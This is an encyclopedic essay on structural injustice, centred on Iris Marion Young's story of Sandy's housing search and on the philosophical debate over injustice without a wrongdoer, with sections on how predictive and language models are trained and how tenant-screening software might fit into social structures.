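# Structural injustice and AI systems

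## What structural injustice is

Structural injustice is injustice that arises from the ordinary workings of institutions, markets and social norms, often while everyone involved obeys the law and means no harm. Philosophers and political theorists apply the term to homelessness, sweatshop labour, health inequalities, and racial disadvantage that persists without openly racist laws. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to software that sorts and scores people. Its exact meaning remains unsettled. In the essay collection *What Is Structural Injustice?*, Browne and McKeown (2024) find "a great deal of confusion" around the term. Much of the debate, though, starts from the work of the American political theorist Iris Marion Young (1949–2006), very often from one story she told.

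Young's *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), a lecture at the University of Kansas, opens with the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who rents a run-down flat in the centre of an American city. She has to leave because a developer has bought the building to turn it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day commuting, so she looks for somewhere nearer. The few flats for rent near the mall cost too much. An agent at a flat-finding service goes out of his way to help. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. Since the bus ride from anywhere she can afford would be long, she puts her savings into the down payment on a car. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, where she plans to give her children the only bedroom and use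 a fold-out bed herself. Then the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do. She no longer has the money, and she and her children face homelessness.

Young thinks Sandy suffers an injustice even though no landlord or agent has mistreated her. Sandy holds a steady job, looks after her children and follows the rules, so she is not at fault. A shortage of decent, cheap housing is also predictable in a city with a healthy private market and no large-scale non-profit building, and it results from the normal running of planning, construction, lending and exchange. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, adds that nobody in an affluent society should live with such insecurity, particularly when other people benefit from the practices that cause it. Young knew that some of her audience would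 dispute her judgment that Sandy's situation is unjust, but she assumed it for the rest of the lecture.

### Young's definition

Young's best-known definition of structural injustice comes from her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). As Beck (2020) quotes it in *Two forms of responsibility*, structural injustice exists wherever social processes put large groups "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of the means to develop and use their capacities, while enabling other people to dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities to develop and use their own. In an earlier version, in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young instead described the advantaged as having "an abundance of resources". The later wording puts more emphasis on what people are able to do.

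The definition applies to large groups, so it covers Sandy only as one of many. Young thought that hundreds of thousands of people across the United States could tell some version of her story. A family that loses its home through a very unlikely chain of events falls outside the definition, though it may need help just as badly and may even have a claim in justice. Young sets no minimum size for the group, but its members must share a predicament because of their position in society.

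Under this definition, a threat of harm can count as structural injustice even if the harm never occurs. Suppose Sandy's brother lends her the deposit at the last minute. She gets the flat and is never counted as homeless, but she has spent months in a position where one refused loan could have left her without a home. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in the first chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, welcomes this feature of the definition because it allows vulnerability itself to be unjust. The word "systematic" then narrows the definition. Everyone runs some risk of losing a home, but people on low wages in a tight rental market run it month after month, for predictable economic reasons.

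Deprivation here means lacking what a person needs to develop and use their abilities, such as a secure home, schooling or health. Domination means living under someone else's power with little say over how they use it. A garment worker whose boss can sack her for falling ill is dominated even when her wages arrive on time. Sandy's main trouble is deprivation, although a tenant with nowhere else to go also can't easily argue with her landlord.

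Wolff has doubts about the last clause, on other people's advantage. He accepts it for domination, which normally requires a dominator. For deprivation, he thinks it makes every loss look like somebody's gain. It also weakens the puzzle in Sandy's case, because anyone who profits from her loss would seem to owe her something. He would rather read the definition as a sufficient condition, so that other unjust processes could also count.

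Young's clause requires that the same processes hold some people back and give others opportunities. It does not require the amounts to match or the gain to come from the loss, so the zero-sum complaint overstates what it requires. The housing market that excluded Sandy also gave young professionals renovated flats close to the city centre, though none of them directly took her home. Wolff is right, however, that a strict reading would leave out a process that impoverished a large group and enriched nobody, which could surely be unjust too.

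Even the full definition needs a view of justice behind it, because many processes produce bad results that nobody intended without wronging anyone. Young's example, in an earlier article, was traffic gridlock. Wolff offers a harder case, in which millions of shoppers move online and thousands of shops lose trade. It is far from obvious that shopkeepers who still make a decent profit have suffered an injustice. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, a handbook chapter on the governance of AI, accordingly split the concept in two. One component is structural explanation, which explains an outcome mainly by the positions and constraints people face rather than by their individual motives. The other is a theory of justice, which supplies the reason for calling the outcome wrong. Someone could accept the structural explanation of Sandy's plight and still deny that it is unjust.

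### Other ways to lose a home

Young distinguishes structural injustice from wrongs that one person does to another, from wrongful policies of states and other powerful institutions, and from bad luck. Housing provides an example of each.

If a landlord doesn't want Black tenants and so tells a Black applicant that a vacant flat is taken, he wrongs her directly, and a court can make him pay damages. Nobody discriminates against Sandy in this way. Even if every bigoted landlord in her city reformed, there would still be too few cheap flats.

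In May 2005 the government of Zimbabwe launched Operation Murambatsvina ("Clear the Filth") and destroyed tens of thousands of homes, some without warning. Many poor families had been renting rooms in backyard extensions that the owners had built without permission. Human Rights Watch, drawing on a United Nations report, concluded that the government knew it was targeting some of the poorest people in the country. The operation harmed a large group, as structural injustice does, but it was a wilfully repressive policy that a government chose and could have chosen not to pursue.

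Young distinguishes social causes from sheer luck. Her example of bad luck is lightning in the 2003 lecture and a hurricane that blows Sandy's house away in the 2011 book. Someone whose house burns down after a lightning strike may be as desperate as Sandy, but no social arrangement caused the lightning. The distinction is harder to draw than it looks. Estlund (2020) remarks in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?* that social causes often shape what a hurricane does. Where cheap housing stands on low ground, for instance, poor people are the first to drown. Young admitted in a footnote to the lecture that she had no space to defend the distinction, though she thought it very important.

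Young accepts that a full account of how poor working people look for homes would include many specific wrongs. She names landlords who let their buildings decay and banks that practise redlining, the refusal to lend in whole neighbourhoods. She wants both blamed and punished, but claims that the housing shortage would remain afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether an injustice can exist when nobody has done anything wrong.

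### Social position

Sandy shares a social position with others who face the same threat. A social structure consists of the rules, norms, resources and physical conditions that shape what people can do. A position is a place in that structure, such as tenant or single parent, that brings typical options and risks. Young takes this idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who described society as a space of many dimensions in which people occupy different positions.

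Social positions depend on one another. There are no tenants without landlords, and what a tenant can do depends on what landlords, lenders and zoning boards are free to do. Powerful people are constrained too. In Himmelreich and Lim's retelling, Sandy's first landlord may have sold the building because he could not afford to maintain it. Sandy also plays a small part in the process that hurts her. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because other people regard them as safer and more comfortable. When enough people act on that belief, suburban rents rise and city neighbourhoods lose the resources that would have made them attractive.

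A person's position is distinct from her character, so a very different woman in Sandy's position would face the same listings, two-year wait and demand for a deposit. If Sandy had searched harder and found the last affordable flat near the mall, another family would have missed out, and the number of households without a decent home would have been the same. Effort and skill help explain who loses in such a market, but somebody has to lose because of the shortage and the positions people hold in relation to it.

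### Where the idea comes from

Young popularised the concept of structural injustice, but it has a long history, according to McKeown's (2021) survey of the field, *Structural injustice*. In *Black Power* (1967), the activist Stokely Carmichael and the political scientist Charles Hamilton distinguished individual from institutional racism. The passage, which Teaching American History reprints, compares two kinds of death in Birmingham, Alabama: those of the children whom white terrorists killed by bombing a church, and those of five hundred Black babies a year who lacked proper food, shelter and medical care. Most of society deplored the bombing but condemned the babies' deaths far less, because they came from "established and respected forces in the society". Two years later, in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung (1969) defined violence as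 any influence that keeps people's physical and mental lives below their potential, and called it structural when no actor commits it. His concept is broader than Young's because it doesn't require anyone else to gain, whereas Carmichael and Hamilton wrote about one group in particular. The earliest use of the phrase "structural injustice" that Estlund has found is from October 1971, when *The New York Times* reported that Catholic bishops at a world synod wanted the Church to count the "structural" injustice of major institutions as sin. Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) analysed the oppression of social groups under five headings, including exploitation and powerlessness, and argued that theories concerned only with distribution miss much of it. In her last years she asked who should act on structural injustice, using sweatshops as her main example. *Responsibility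 for Justice* develops themes that she had worked on throughout her career, as its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes.

### Models, training and deployment

Young wrote about landlords, lenders and planners. Many institutions now use artificial intelligence for part of the decisions such people make. Himmelreich and Lim understand artificial intelligence as statistical methods that learn from data to predict or decide.

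A predictive model is a mathematical procedure that takes in facts and produces a result. A simple model for a landlord might take an applicant's income, debts and number of late payments, multiply each by a number called a weight, and add up the products to get a score. A computer can set the weights using training data, which in this case are a company's records of past tenants, including whether each fell behind with the rent. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the outcome for the tenants in the records, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times. The finished model can then score people whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some of the patterns it learned from the records reflect who could afford what in the tenants' city at the time.

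A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns in a similar way on a much larger scale. It has billions of weights or more, and its training data include enormous collections of text. It learns to predict the next small piece of text, roughly the next word. This first stage gives the model a command of language and a great deal of knowledge, but it does not make the model helpful. A model that has completed only this stage may respond to a question about eviction with three more questions, as if it were continuing a page of exam questions.

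Post-training is the further training that shapes how a language model behaves. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also ask people to pick the better of two answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Some ratings now come from other AI models, and developers also use automatic checks, such as whether code runs. All of these methods shape the weights according to somebody's view of what makes a good answer.

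Deployment means putting a trained model to use in a particular institution or product, and it involves choices that training leaves open. A charity could use a rent-arrears score to decide whom to offer a deposit loan, while a landlord could use the same score to decide whom to turn away. Whoever deploys the model also sets the cut-off and decides whether a person reviews the result and whether applicants can see and correct their files.

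In a version of Sandy's case that includes such a model, she finds the flat forty-five minutes from work, and the landlord sends her details to a screening company before anyone mentions a deposit. Her savings have just gone, she has a new car loan, and the sale of her old building may have left an eviction case against her name. She gets a low score, and the landlord, who has nothing against her, lets the flat to the next applicant. The company's engineers have never heard of her, and their model may well predict arrears accurately.

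The software may change little about Sandy's case. Her position still produces the outcome, everyone still follows accepted rules, and the last obstacle is now a score instead of a deposit. The software could even help some people like her, if landlords who trusted it stopped asking for three months' rent. But each landlord in Young's story could make an exception, even if they all set similar terms. If most landlords buy scores from one company, a single low score counts against Sandy with most of them, and a few people can change the rule for the whole city by changing a model. It is unclear whether the software just adds a step to a process that nobody controls or gives somebody control over it.

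## Whether there can be an injustice without a wrongdoer

Young told Sandy's story so that no landlord or agent in it did anything wrong. The philosopher David Estlund asks how Sandy can then have been wronged, which he calls the culprit problem. He thinks structural injustice has become too much a part of political criticism for the term to refer to nothing, but he also thinks its defenders need to explain how such a wrong is possible.

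Sandy needs a flat whether her situation is unjust or merely bad, but the difference affects what she can reasonably feel and say. Resentment and indignation make sense as responses to a wrong. Someone who stubs a toe on a stone may curse it, but the stone has not wronged them. If Sandy is only unfortunate, her resentment of her city is a similar mistake.

### The hurricane argument

In the 2020 draft of his paper, Estlund argues against what he calls purely structural injustice, meaning injustice that consists wholly in features of a social structure, whatever anybody did or felt. The argument runs as follows:

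1. A condition is an injustice only if it warrants resentment or a similar attitude of grievance.
2. Nobody has grounds to resent what a hurricane does, so far as the damage is natural.
3. Any structural pattern, described without mention of its causes, could in principle have natural causes.
4. So no such pattern warrants resentment by itself, and structure alone cannot make a condition unjust.

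The third premise is the surprising one, though it is easy to accept for deprivation: a run of hurricanes could ruin the finances and prospects of people in one region and spare everyone else. It is harder to accept for domination. Estlund borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, on which one person dominates another if he is in a position to interfere in her affairs with impunity. He then imagines a town called Plainville, where the police have long kept stronger residents from mugging weaker ones. A hurricane destroys the police force and any chance of replacing it for several years. On Pettit's account, the strong now dominate the weak because they can mug them without fear of punishment, even if none of them ever does.

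He gives a similar recipe for patterns of behaviour. Suppose some employers innocently tend to hire men, an equal number innocently tend to hire women, and the rest have no tendency either way. A pandemic then happens to kill mostly employers in the last two groups. Businesses now hire a disproportionate number of men, although no surviving employer has changed their hiring habits.

Estlund assumes that natural events are not wrongs. He does not assume that every wrong needs a culprit, because Young denies exactly that. His conclusion is therefore only that unequal deprivation is not enough for injustice. Young's defenders can accept this and reply that the deprivation's social origin makes the difference, since her definition refers to *social* processes. Estlund then asks why, if nobody in the process acted wrongly, a cause that runs through leases and bank loans should warrant resentment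 when one that runs through wind and rain does not.

One possible reply is that people make the rules of the housing market and enforce them on each other, so they owe each other a justification for them, whereas nobody owes Sandy a justification for a storm. Estlund discusses the philosopher Rainer Forst's version of this idea and objects that only conduct calls for justification. If the reply depends on how people are treating Sandy, it is again a judgment about what people do. Everyone might still be free of blame. A bailiff, for example, may have every excuse for carrying out an eviction under a bad law. But Estlund would count the eviction as an excused individual wrong, since his test is whether anybody acted wrongly, not whether anybody deserves punishment.

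### Looking for culprits in Sandy's case

Estlund thinks that anyone who calls a condition structurally unjust must choose among three options, each with a drawback: trace the wrong to culpable people, explain how there can be a wrong without them, or concede that the condition is bad but not wrong.

The search for wrongdoers can go further than Young allowed. She cleared the landlord and the agent of wrongdoing and stopped there. Estlund also asks about officials, lobbyists, voters, and people who neglected to vote. He points out that people can be at fault for omissions and carelessness, and that their actions can wrong others even after they die. A builder who ignores the building code wrongs the people inside if the building collapses decades later, even if he died long before.

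Sandy's city could easily contain faults of all these kinds. Perhaps the council watched jobs move to the suburbs for twenty years and never approved cheap flats there. Perhaps suburban voters backed a ban on apartment buildings to protect the value of their houses, without considering who would be shut out. Bankers who practised redlining in the 1950s may all be dead, but they helped determine where decent housing is today. Estlund suspects that a search for such faults would find culprits in Sandy's case and in most of what people call structural racism.

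But Young's defence of the landlord may also apply to the officials. A councillor may have fought for the flats and lost. A voter may have picked the better of two poor housing policies. Estlund accepts that an old pattern can persist despite everyone's best efforts, because nobody knows which reform would work, or because the reform would demand more of each person than morality requires.

Tracing also makes Sandy's claim depend on how the shortage came about. Two cities could have the same shortage, the same rents and the same two-year wait for a subsidy, but in one, officials long ago took bribes to keep cheap housing out, while in the other, honest officials underestimated how fast the population would grow. If injustice needs a culprit, Sandy suffers an injustice in the first city and a misfortune in the second, although her life is identical in both. Some people will accept this result,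 but it is strange if the concept of injustice was supposed to describe her position.

People may well be at fault now for leaving the shortage in place, but that doesn't explain what was wrong with the shortage before they failed to deal with it. Estlund calls this the "unjust already" problem. If the shortage was already unjust, their failure cannot be what made it so. If it was not, their duty to deal with it was like the duty to help after an earthquake.

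Conceding that Sandy's situation is bad but not wrong avoids these difficulties. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman leans this way, suggesting that Sandy might be the victim of a misfortune, whom others have a duty to help. In practice this might change very little. Wolff, who thinks that some structural harms are not injustices, still sees strong reason for society to remedy them. But Sandy would be asking for help instead of demanding what others owe her, and people who protest against structural racism or sexism would have to give up their accusation. Estlund says that this would be a profound revision of the idea of structural injustice.

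### Anger at a structure

Estlund's 2024 article in the journal *Ethics* recast the problem as a dilemma, which Collins sets out in *Rage Against the Machine*, a reply for the same journal. If injustice requires culprits, the concept excludes many cases that people want it to cover. If it doesn't require them, the victims' anger seems to have no proper target.

The article gives the example of a Black patient who will die unless surgeons cut him open and sew him up today. Dr Slice can only cut and Dr Patch can only sew. Both are racists, and neither is willing to help. Neither procedure is any use without the other, so each doctor's refusal excuses the other's. The patient dies, and it is hard to say which doctor acted wrongly.

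In the published version, Estlund does not rule out that social causes could warrant resentment without culprits, but he finds it far from clear how this could be explained. Collins reads his closing pages as saying that the best we can hope for is to find plenty of culprits, including dead and negligent ones, admit that the rest of the situation is bad, and resent only the culprits. Estlund grants that this leaves the idea of structural injustice "rough and disunified".

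Estlund (2025) has since suggested, in *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, the abstract of an online talk, why people might see a wrong where there is none. Structures that hurt one group and favour another look very much like the results of deliberate favouritism, so they give an impression of wrongdoing, just as a person can feel in danger on a ledge he knows to be safe. This is a good reason not to rely only on a gut reaction to Sandy's story, but it does not show that the reaction is mistaken, since people also feel in danger on ledges that are unsafe.

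Collins tries to provide the missing explanation. She thinks a social structure is an object made up of people in roles, much as a machine is made up of parts. The structure can then be the target of anger, and the people in it can be the audience. Philosophers have proposed various purposes for blame, such as protesting, spreading moral understanding, and showing commitment to a norm. Anger at patriarchy can serve these purposes by getting the attention of the people whose actions keep patriarchy going, without accusing each of them. These people can even answer for patriarchy, as a head of government may apologise for something the state did centuries ago. Collins's account does not justify resenting hurricanes, because they are not made up of people.

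The weak point in the argument is the step from what anger achieves to what deserves anger. An angry speech against an innocent man can also teach the crowd a norm. Collins excludes such cases by requiring that the target consist of the audience, and that the audience reproduce the features people are angry about. This requirement separates the cases correctly, but it doesn't quite explain why the anger it allows is fitting as well as useful.

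Monaghan and Sankaran, in *Putting the "Structural" back in "Structural Injustice"*, reject Estlund's first premise instead. They argue that resentment presupposes a responsible agent, and the point of the concept of structural injustice is that often there is none, so it makes little sense to test the concept by asking whether resentment is warranted. In another paper, Sankaran draws a comparison with physics, where engineers describe turbulent water with equations that treat it as continuous, although it consists of molecules, because adding up the molecules one by one gives hopeless results. Moral ideas that fit a dispute between two people may be just as unsuitable for describing a housing market.

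This reply seems more promising, but it also has a drawback. It needs something other than resentment to distinguish injustice from misfortune, and the obvious candidate is a theory of what just arrangements would be.

### Conduct or arrangements

Not everyone believes such a theory can exist apart from the rules for individual conduct. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Estlund quotes, writes: "Once everyone has done everything justice requires of them, the world is just." This view is appealing because justice concerns what people owe each other, and an injustice that remained after everyone had met their obligations would be one that nobody was obliged to prevent or correct. However, Anderson's sentence leaves open how much justice requires. If it requires citizens to set up and maintain fair institutions, a city full of Sandys is strong evidence that some of them have not done so.

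The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that only human conduct can be just or unjust. The distribution of income in a market results from millions of people pursuing their own ends under general rules, and nobody decides who ends up with what. He thought that calling this distribution unjust treats the market as a person who hands out shares. Hayek accepted that the state could guarantee a minimum income, but he did not see this as correcting an injustice. He also feared that a government determined to make the results just would have to direct more and more of what people do.

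Sandy's case shows the force of this argument. The developer paid the owner's price for the building, and the suburban landlord asks everyone for the same deposit. Someone who thinks the outcome is unjust should be able to say which of these exchanges the law should have stopped, and there may be no good answer.

The American philosopher John Rawls thought there could be an injustice without a wrongdoer. People can make fair agreements only under certain background conditions, such as reasonably equal opportunities and no great imbalance of bargaining power. Rawls argued that these conditions tend to wear away even when everyone acts fairly, so that the invisible hand, as he put it, "guides things in the wrong direction".

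In a hypothetical town, every family starts out owning a house of similar value. In hard years some families sell, at a fair price, to luckier neighbours. The buyers rent the houses out, buy more with the proceeds and leave them all to their children. After two generations a few families own most of the town, and everyone else signs whatever lease they offer. Nobody has cheated, but the tenants are not free to walk away from an agreement as both sides were at the start. Someone who inspected the contracts one at a time would not find this problem.

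This seems a good answer to Hayek, because it doesn't treat the market as a person. Legislatures choose the rules of inheritance, zoning and tenancy, and anybody can criticise a rule for what it predictably does when people follow it. The answer works less well against Estlund, but he points out that Rawls, too, calls such injustice a moral wrong without making clear what makes it wrong and not just bad, so Young is at least no worse off than Rawls.

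Levy, in *To promote an injustice which was no part of their intention*, suspects that critics and friends of markets have talked past each other. The critics distrust talk of an invisible hand, and the friends hear "structural injustice" as another name for the social justice that Hayek dismissed. Levy finds in Young's work the idea that injustice could be emergent, arising from many actions together and not reducible to breaches of the rules of just conduct. People who believe that markets produce prosperity nobody intended should at least take this idea seriously.

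### How much power anyone has to change it

The argument so far concerns cases in which nobody is at fault, but McKeown doubts there are many. In her chapter in Browne and McKeown's collection, she criticizes Young for paying too little attention to power and divides structural injustice into three types according to what powerful agents could do about it.

In *pure* structural injustice, nobody intended or could foresee the outcome, and no agent can put it right. McKeown's tentative example is climate change. She accepts that states and corporations could do far more to limit it and that some have knowingly made it worse, but she thinks stopping it arguably means replacing an economic system that depends on endless growth. Climate change is not a very good example, because she defines pure cases as unforeseeable and scientists have been predicting warming for decades. She also wonders whether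 any pure cases exist.

Structural injustice is *avoidable* when it is foreseeable and somebody with the power to remedy it fails to do so. McKeown puts housing, including Sandy's case, in this category. She draws on *Evicted* (2016), the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of Milwaukee. In American housing courts, about 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer and 90 per cent of tenants do not. A legal aid programme for families in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases between 2005 and 2008. Desmond also proposes that the government give every low-income family a voucher towards its rent. Governments are already involved in housing, since they protect the landlord's right to set the rent and send armed officers to remove tenants.

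In *deliberate* structural injustice, powerful agents keep the injustice going because they profit from it. McKeown's example is sweatshop labour. She argues that multinational clothing companies protect their supply of cheap labour by lobbying, writing weak standards for themselves and manipulating consumers.

The housing example matters most for Estlund's puzzle. Young offered Sandy's case as a wrong that nobody in particular had committed. If McKeown is right, legislators had the evidence and the means to prevent it, so the search for culprits in government looks much more likely to succeed.

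In *Structural Injustice* (2019), as Browne quotes them, Madison Powers and Ruth Faden also deny that cases with "relatively benign" origins can be neatly separated from cases of exploitation and exclusion. They list human trafficking, police misconduct and voter suppression as familiar examples of structural injustice. Estlund thinks they may misread Young, who said that structural injustice can arise without individual wrongs but did not say that it usually does. He is probably right about Young, but Powers and Faden are right that real cases tend to be mixed, and that a theory built on examples of innocent landlords may describe them poorly.

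Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, praises the book in which McKeown develops her three types but has two main complaints, one of which is about intention. The idea of structural injustice was meant to shift attention from individual wrongdoers to the conditions in which they act. The deliberate type returns attention to the wrongdoers, and Bufacchi fears that it amounts to personal injustice on a large scale. He adds that McKeown never analyses what it is to intend an outcome. A clothing company may want only cheap shirts and regret its workers' poverty as a side effect. It is unclear whether that makes the injustice deliberate or merely avoidable.

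The fear that structural injustice reduces to individual wrongdoing seems exaggerated. A company that runs sweatshops in a poor country could have the same intentions in a country with strong unions and plenty of good jobs, but it could not find workers there. Its intentions help explain why the sweatshops persist, but workers accept the jobs because they lack alternatives.

Bufacchi also objects that McKeown says a great deal about structures but very little about what makes them unjust, and this objection is harder to answer. McKeown calls a structure unjust when it results in the domination or oppression of social groups and, following Young, describes oppression as preventing people from fulfilling their potential. Bufacchi remarks that he has never met anyone who has fulfilled their potential, so on this definition injustice is everywhere and nobody could ever end it.

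The three types sort injustices by who could change them, so they cannot fill this gap. Many acceptable or even admirable policies cause foreseeable and avoidable losses. When a council closes a shopping street to cars, it can predict that the petrol station on the corner will lose money, and it could leave the street open, but that alone does not make the station's owner a victim of injustice.

### Browne on untraceability

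Unlike McKeown, who includes powerful wrongdoers in the concept, Browne excludes them by definition. In her chapter, the defining feature of structural injustice is that nobody can trace the harm to the acts of a particular person, group or organisation. It results from great numbers of people and institutions pursuing lawful and accepted aims. She acknowledges that this definition is stricter than anything in Young. It excludes trafficking and police misconduct, although untraceable poverty may have made the victims vulnerable.

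Browne's example is Rosa, who rents a house in the suburbs of London with her partner and children because she has to commute to a job in the centre. Her family adds a little to the competition for housing that prices other people out. No one could trace a particular man's homelessness to Rosa's lease, though, and it may also stem partly from a poor childhood, a bad school, mental illness and an unstable economy. Rosa contributes to the background conditions of homelessness, but Browne does not think she is at fault.

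She contrasts this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni. Fifty million people have light switches that also send a tiny current to a man strapped to a torture machine. No single switch makes a difference he can feel, but together they cause him severe pain. Sangiovanni thinks that structural injustice works like this, and that people who know of their contribution and ignore it are at fault. Browne replies that everybody can find out who is connected to the man, and that a fairly simple change to the electricity supply would free him, whereas nobody can fix a housing market that way.

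Untraceable harms can become traceable. Browne cites the broadcaster David Attenborough, who said in 2019 that fifty years earlier people did not know they were changing the climate. Once scientists had established the connection, some everyday conduct became open to moral criticism and later to legal restriction. Browne thinks that machine learning may expose more such connections by finding patterns in very large amounts of data. But she also notes that people may make some connections harder to trace when they hand tasks over to deep neural networks, whose decisions are hard to inspect.

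This helps explain the limits of blame, but it is less convincing as a definition of structural injustice. What people can trace depends on what they know. On Browne's view, a structural injustice could become another kind of injustice if economists published a paper tracing its causes, even if the tenants' lives did not change. Her definition also excludes much of the sweatshop case, which Young used as a main example. And being able to trace a harm's causes is different from being able to end it. For example, a government could build Sandy a flat even if nobody could say which leases, loans and planning decisions left her without one.

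### What a claim of structural injustice must show

One can use the concept without settling whether any injustice is wholly free of wrongdoers. In his chapter of the same collection, Wolff identifies four elements of structural injustice: a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust. For most purposes, these reduce to a process, a pattern and a standard.

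The process consists of the rules and practices that keep producing the outcome, so neither a lightning strike nor a single landlord's bigotry passes this part of the test. In Sandy's case, the rules and practices include zoning, mortgage lending, the shortage of subsidies and the customary deposit. A critic has to explain how they work together, but does not have to prove that everyone involved is innocent.

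The pattern has to follow social position. To establish this, the critic needs to compare positions rather than just list families who lost their homes. The comparison might show, for instance, that low-paid tenants with children face the threat of losing their homes far more often than other people who behave just as carefully.

Writers on structural injustice are most likely to leave out the standard by which they judge a process unjust. Wolff suggests several. A process may be unjust because it further harms people who are already badly off. It may upset plans that people had good reason to make, as when a family moves somewhere for the bus service and the city cancels it at short notice. It may also do damage far out of proportion to its purpose, as when a small change to the tax code ruins a few small firms. Rawls's background conditions and Pettit's account of domination offer further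 standards. These standards won't always lead to the same conclusion. The shopkeepers in Wolff's example of online shopping may have lost trade that they reasonably counted on, but they are not badly off. So the critic has to choose a standard and defend it, and a follower of Hayek will probably reject whichever one the critic chooses.

Suppose researchers discover that a tenant-screening model gives single parents lower scores than other applicants. To show that this pattern is an injustice, they would still have to find out how landlords use the scores and whether rejected families can get a decent home elsewhere. They would also have to explain why a landlord should bear the risk of unpaid rent, which the difference in scores does not explain.

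## What a social structure is, and whether AI systems are part of one

The zoning rules, loans and deposits in Sandy's case are part of a social structure. Theorists largely agree about what such a structure includes, but they disagree about whether it is anything more than what people do. This disagreement affects how to think about a tenant-screening model, which could be just another part of what landlords do or a constraint on both landlords and tenants.

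### Rules, causes and practices

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens held that structures consist of rules and resources. People know and follow rules as they do grammar, mostly without being able to state them. Resources are whatever helps people get what they want in dealing with others, such as money, land or knowledge. Someone who orders a coffee in English unintentionally helps keep the language going, and Giddens thought that people reproduce every structure in this way. He wrote that a structure "is present only in its instantiation". A landlord who asks for three months' deposit because other landlords do makes it a little more normal for the next landlord to ask for the same.

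McKeown, in her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, thinks this is a poor foundation for a theory of injustice, and that Young was wrong to combine it with a rival theory that contradicts it. She prefers the rival, the critical realism of the British sociologist Margaret Archer, which holds that structures and people are separate things with their own effects. Critical realists compare structures to water, which puts out fires although hydrogen and oxygen do not. Archer describes change as a cycle. People inherit a structure, which gives them positions and the interests that go with them. Some act to keep the structure and others to change it. The result is a modified structure, often one that nobody wanted, which the next people inherit.

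On this account, Sandy's landlord could sell her building without her consent because property law gave him that power before they met. Their positions also gave them different interests. He gains from keeping the housing market as it is, while she would gain from changing it but has a reason to keep quiet because she needs a good reference.

McKeown's claim that Giddens cannot explain any of this seems too strong. English exists only because people speak it, yet no single speaker can change its grammar. A defender of Giddens could say that property law has power over Sandy because judges, bailiffs and landlords keep acting on it. But Archer's account better explains how the past affects people now. People who have since died or moved away built much of what Sandy faces, which is hard to explain with a theory that locates structure in the moment of action.

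In another chapter of the collection, the American philosopher Sally Haslanger starts from social practices, which are learned patterns of behaviour that let people coordinate in producing, sharing out or getting rid of things they consider valuable or harmful. Practices depend on shared meanings. Where people do not regard grasshoppers as food, farmers don't raise them, shops don't sell them and nobody learns to cook them, which seems to confirm that grasshoppers are not food. A structure is the network of relations that such practices set up. It is distinct from the particular people in it, just as the role of a rook in chess is distinct from any piece of wood.

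Haslanger gives three reasons why unjust practices last. People who depart from a practice risk being misunderstood or shunned. Practices also distribute power, including the power to enforce them. And physical things are hard to change. For example, a teacher cannot hold a discussion in a circle if the desks are bolted to the floor in rows. Haslanger calls the equipment that supports a practice its apparatus, and her examples include pots and pans, vehicles, and algorithms.

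She mentions algorithms only in that list, but her account fits tenant screening well. Screening involves a shared meaning (a low score marks a risky tenant), a distribution of power (landlords may refuse whom they like) and an apparatus of software and records. Giddens's account fits less well. If the software applies the cut-off automatically and the landlord sees only a list of approved names, the rule that excludes Sandy may exist only in a file and not in anybody's head. But Giddens was right that a structure needs people who keep acting on it, because the file has no effect unless people use it.

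### How a structural explanation works

In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces that a class of 50 will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final paper and gets the A. Writing a good paper doesn't fully explain her grade, because several other students may have written good papers too. She got the A because her paper was the best and the teacher would give only one A.

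Mary's talent helps explain why she got the A instead of John, but not why forty-nine students went without one. Explaining that requires the grading rule, which makes the explanation structural.

This explanation can be tested. It predicts that if all fifty students work twice as hard, there will still be one A, and that if Mary drops out, somebody else will get it. It also predicts that the number of As can rise, with the same papers, if the teacher abolishes the quota. If five brilliant papers earned five As one year, that would show that the teacher was not applying the rule. Similarly, if a city taught low-paid tenants to search for housing more effectively and homelessness fell by half, with no new flats or subsidies, that would cast serious doubt on the structural explanation of Sandy's plight.

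Many structural explanations are much vaguer than this. Smart and Kasirzadeh repeat Haslanger's three rival explanations of why women remain economically worse off than men: women are by nature less suited to well-paid work, they choose children over careers, or they are part of an economic structure that keeps reproducing their disadvantage. The structural explanation is nearly impossible to refute as stated, because "structure" could account for almost any result. It becomes testable once somebody names a mechanism. If, for example, employers pay a large premium for long and unpredictable hours, which mothers can seldom work, then the gap should be smaller in occupations with flexible hours, even among women with the same preferences. Himmelreich and Lim report that sceptics dismiss structural claims as "causally free-flowing conjectures", and naming a mechanism is the best way to answer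 them.

Smart and Kasirzadeh want such explanations for software too. Engineers have methods for finding which inputs affected a model's output. These methods might show Sandy that late payments lowered her score, but not why people in her position pay late more often than others.

### Product, tool or part

A tenant-screening model is a product of a social structure because it was trained on records from a particular housing market. It is also a tool that landlords use within that structure. Both points are uncontroversial and also apply to a landlord's spreadsheet. It is harder to say whether a model can be *part* of the structure, as tenancy law and the custom of charging a deposit are. Himmelreich and Lim raise this question and leave it open.

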